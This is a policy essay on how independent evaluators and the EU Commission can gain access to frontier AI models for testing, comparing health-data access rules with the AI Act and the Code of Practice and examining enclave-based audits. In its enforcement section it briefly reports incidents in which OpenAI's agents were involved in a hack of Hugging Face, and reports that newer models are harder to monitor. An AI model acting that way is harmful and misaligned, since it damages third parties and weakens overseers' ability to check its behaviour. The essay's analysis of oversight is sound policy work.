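Article 73 requires "state-of-the-art technical and organisational measures" but does not mention confidential computing, the industry's name for enclave technology, so an access body could use an enclave but does not have to. The Commission must set more detailed requirements by 26 March 2027. Lehväslaiho, Lodenius and colleagues (2025) have already drafted some for an EU-funded project in *Draft technical, functional and security specifications of Secure Processing Environments*.

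The rules on trade secrets are the most relevant to AI audits. A drug company cannot withhold data simply because they contain trade secrets. It must identify the sensitive parts and explain why they need protection, and the access body then decides what safeguards to impose. The access body, rather than the company, also judges whether a serious risk to the secrets remains. If one does, the access body must refuse the application.

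A hospital can also apply to become a "trusted health data holder". If approved, it assesses applications to use its data and hosts the analysis in its own secure environment, but the access body makes the final decision on each application. A similar arrangement for AI would let a developer host a test but not choose the evaluator.

Most of the rules on reuse apply only from 26 March 2029, and those for genetic data, clinical trials and some other categories apply from 2031. No company has therefore used this procedure yet, so it is unknown whether the access bodies will meet their deadlines.

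### What developers accept when they sign the Code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. These developers must test for dangerous capabilities and assess the risks. They can meet these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, or in another way.

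Hurel and colleagues report that developers who sign the Code commit to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". Where appropriate, this includes access to the model's internals and to versions without safeguards. But Charnock and colleagues point out that the Code does not explain what "appropriate" access means in practice. Access may follow "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods, and Charnock and colleagues match these to their own three levels of access. On that reading, a developer could sometimes satisfy the Code by showing evaluators only the model's answers.

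The Code also has two main exceptions. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process, or if the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. The second exception is understandable while there are few evaluators, but the developer itself conducts the search and makes the appointment.

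If a developer refuses an evaluator access to a model, there is no equivalent of the health data access body that could grant it. SecureBio, for example, cannot apply for a permit to test a Gemini model.

### What the Commission can demand

*Article 92* of the AI Act allows the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate a model without the developer's agreement if the developer's information is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and can request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". According to the Commission's *Article 92* summary, the AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer, and the developer must comply with an access request or face a fine.

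The European Commission can evaluate AI models before release, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). These powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

A more detailed regulation followed on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The regulation's text on EUR-Lex requires each access decision to specify the technical means, components, conditions and time limit. The Commission can also demand a minimum speed, without which a slow connection could make a large test impractical. The law firm CMS reported that the draft would let the Commission request model weights and access to the hosting infrastructure. The final wording on "technical means, tools, components" seems broad enough to cover both.

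It also seems broad enough to cover enclaves, although the AI Act's clause on access does not mention them. The Commission could order a developer to load its weights into an enclave run by a neutral host, and then submit its own secret prompts. This would require no new law, and it would remove the main weakness of the Gemini evaluation, which was that Google held most of the roles.

The claim that access to models rests mostly on agreement is therefore true for independent evaluators but not for the Commission:

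| | Health data permit | Outside evaluation under the Code | Commission evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start it? | Any person or organisation with a permitted purpose | The developer | The AI Office |
| Who decides on access? | The health data access body | The developer, within its commitments | The Commission |
| What rules apply to the secure environment? | Article 73 and detailed requirements due in 2027 | No shared international standard | Conditions set in each decision |
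| When does it apply? | Mostly from March 2029 | Already, for developers who signed | Since August 2026 |

### Enforcement so far

The Commission has used its new powers cautiously. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal questions to developers on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. The AI Office also opened a channel for whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

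After incidents involving OpenAI's agents, including a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face, a European Commission spokesman said on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall in connection with specific incidents.

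*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about how many incidents had occurred and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. In an open letter, three civil society groups and several researchers urged EU leaders to move on to evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They argued that the strictest obligations still depend on developers' own declarations, which the EU needs the capacity to check.

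The AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Outside experts could help, and the AI Office has held a workshop on how qualified and independent they should be (European Commission, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*). But a unit this small cannot test every important model in depth, so independent evaluators will still matter.

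### Proposals to fill the gap

In a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, Hurel and colleagues rate how much each type of access to a model contributes to each security risk. For example, they rate the risk of model theft as high when someone can read the model's internals and medium when someone can only question it in the ordinary way. They rate permission to change the internals as the most dangerous overall. They base these ratings on published research, known incidents and expert judgement, not on measured rates of theft.

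The proposed safeguards address these risks. Enclaves would protect the weights, logins would expire automatically, and contracts would require evaluators to destroy data afterwards. Developers, evaluators and policymakers would also agree on definitions of access, develop shared security standards and exchange information about incidents.

This could eventually produce something like Article 73 for AI models, but the proposal makes developers alone responsible for the technical safeguards, including enclaves. That is reasonable for protecting weights, but an evaluator with secret prompts should not have to rely on an enclave that only the developer controls. The proposal also creates no authority that could overrule a refusal.

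Brundage, who works at AVERI, and colleagues focus on the auditors. They propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States. It would be a non-profit whose standards would need government approval, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Auditors who acted in good faith and followed best practice would get legal protection.

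They would also make audits more attractive to developers. Governments could require audits when buying AI systems and could make developers who sell to them carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. The audits would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. Their conclusions would lapse automatically when important assumptions no longer held, for instance after a major change to the model.

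AVERI would benefit from more auditing, but the new body would also constrain it. The proposal addresses a weakness in the Code by giving someone other than the developer a say in which auditors are qualified. It still relies largely on incentives, so a developer that did not need government contracts could decline an audit.

The two proposals would work better alongside a right to apply for access. An accredited evaluator could ask the AI Office for permission to test a particular model, and the office would have to decide within a fixed time and give reasons. The health regulation already provides a template.

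### The case against compulsory access

Security is again the strongest objection. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that giving outsiders no access before release minimises the risk of leaks, but evaluators would then find dangerous abilities only after the public could use them.

They also argue that the benefits of wider access might outweigh the risks, because companies often volunteer for outside assessments. That is weak evidence for compulsory access, since volunteers can choose the evaluator and negotiate the terms. A better reply is that the Commission can choose an API for a simple test and use an enclave only for questions that need deeper access.

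A more practical problem is that access takes up staff time and a long evaluation can delay a release. The health regulation's timetable would not work for frontier models, because a model might no longer be new after a five-month wait. An access body for AI would have to approve evaluators and standard test arrangements before the model was ready. Health data access bodies can charge applicants fees in proportion to the bodies' costs. If an AI access body did the same, small non-profit evaluators might need public funding to pay the fees.

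A law that required enclaves by name could also tie audits to a few hardware companies. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA would decide which machines could produce an acceptable attestation. Google might have to move Gemini from its own chips to NVIDIA's for an audit, and a new chip maker could lose customers because regulators did not yet recognise its enclaves. The law might also keep requiring a particular technology after researchers had broken it, as they did with the TEE.fail attack.

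These are good reasons not to name a particular product in law, but the law could still make access compulsory. George and colleagues point out that European data protection law requires state-of-the-art security and that the state of the art changes during a system's lifetime. They designed their framework so that its cryptographic methods can be replaced. A law on audits could likewise require that the developer cannot read the prompts and that the evaluator cannot copy the weights. The regulator could then approve any method that met both conditions and withdraw approval if someone found a way around it.
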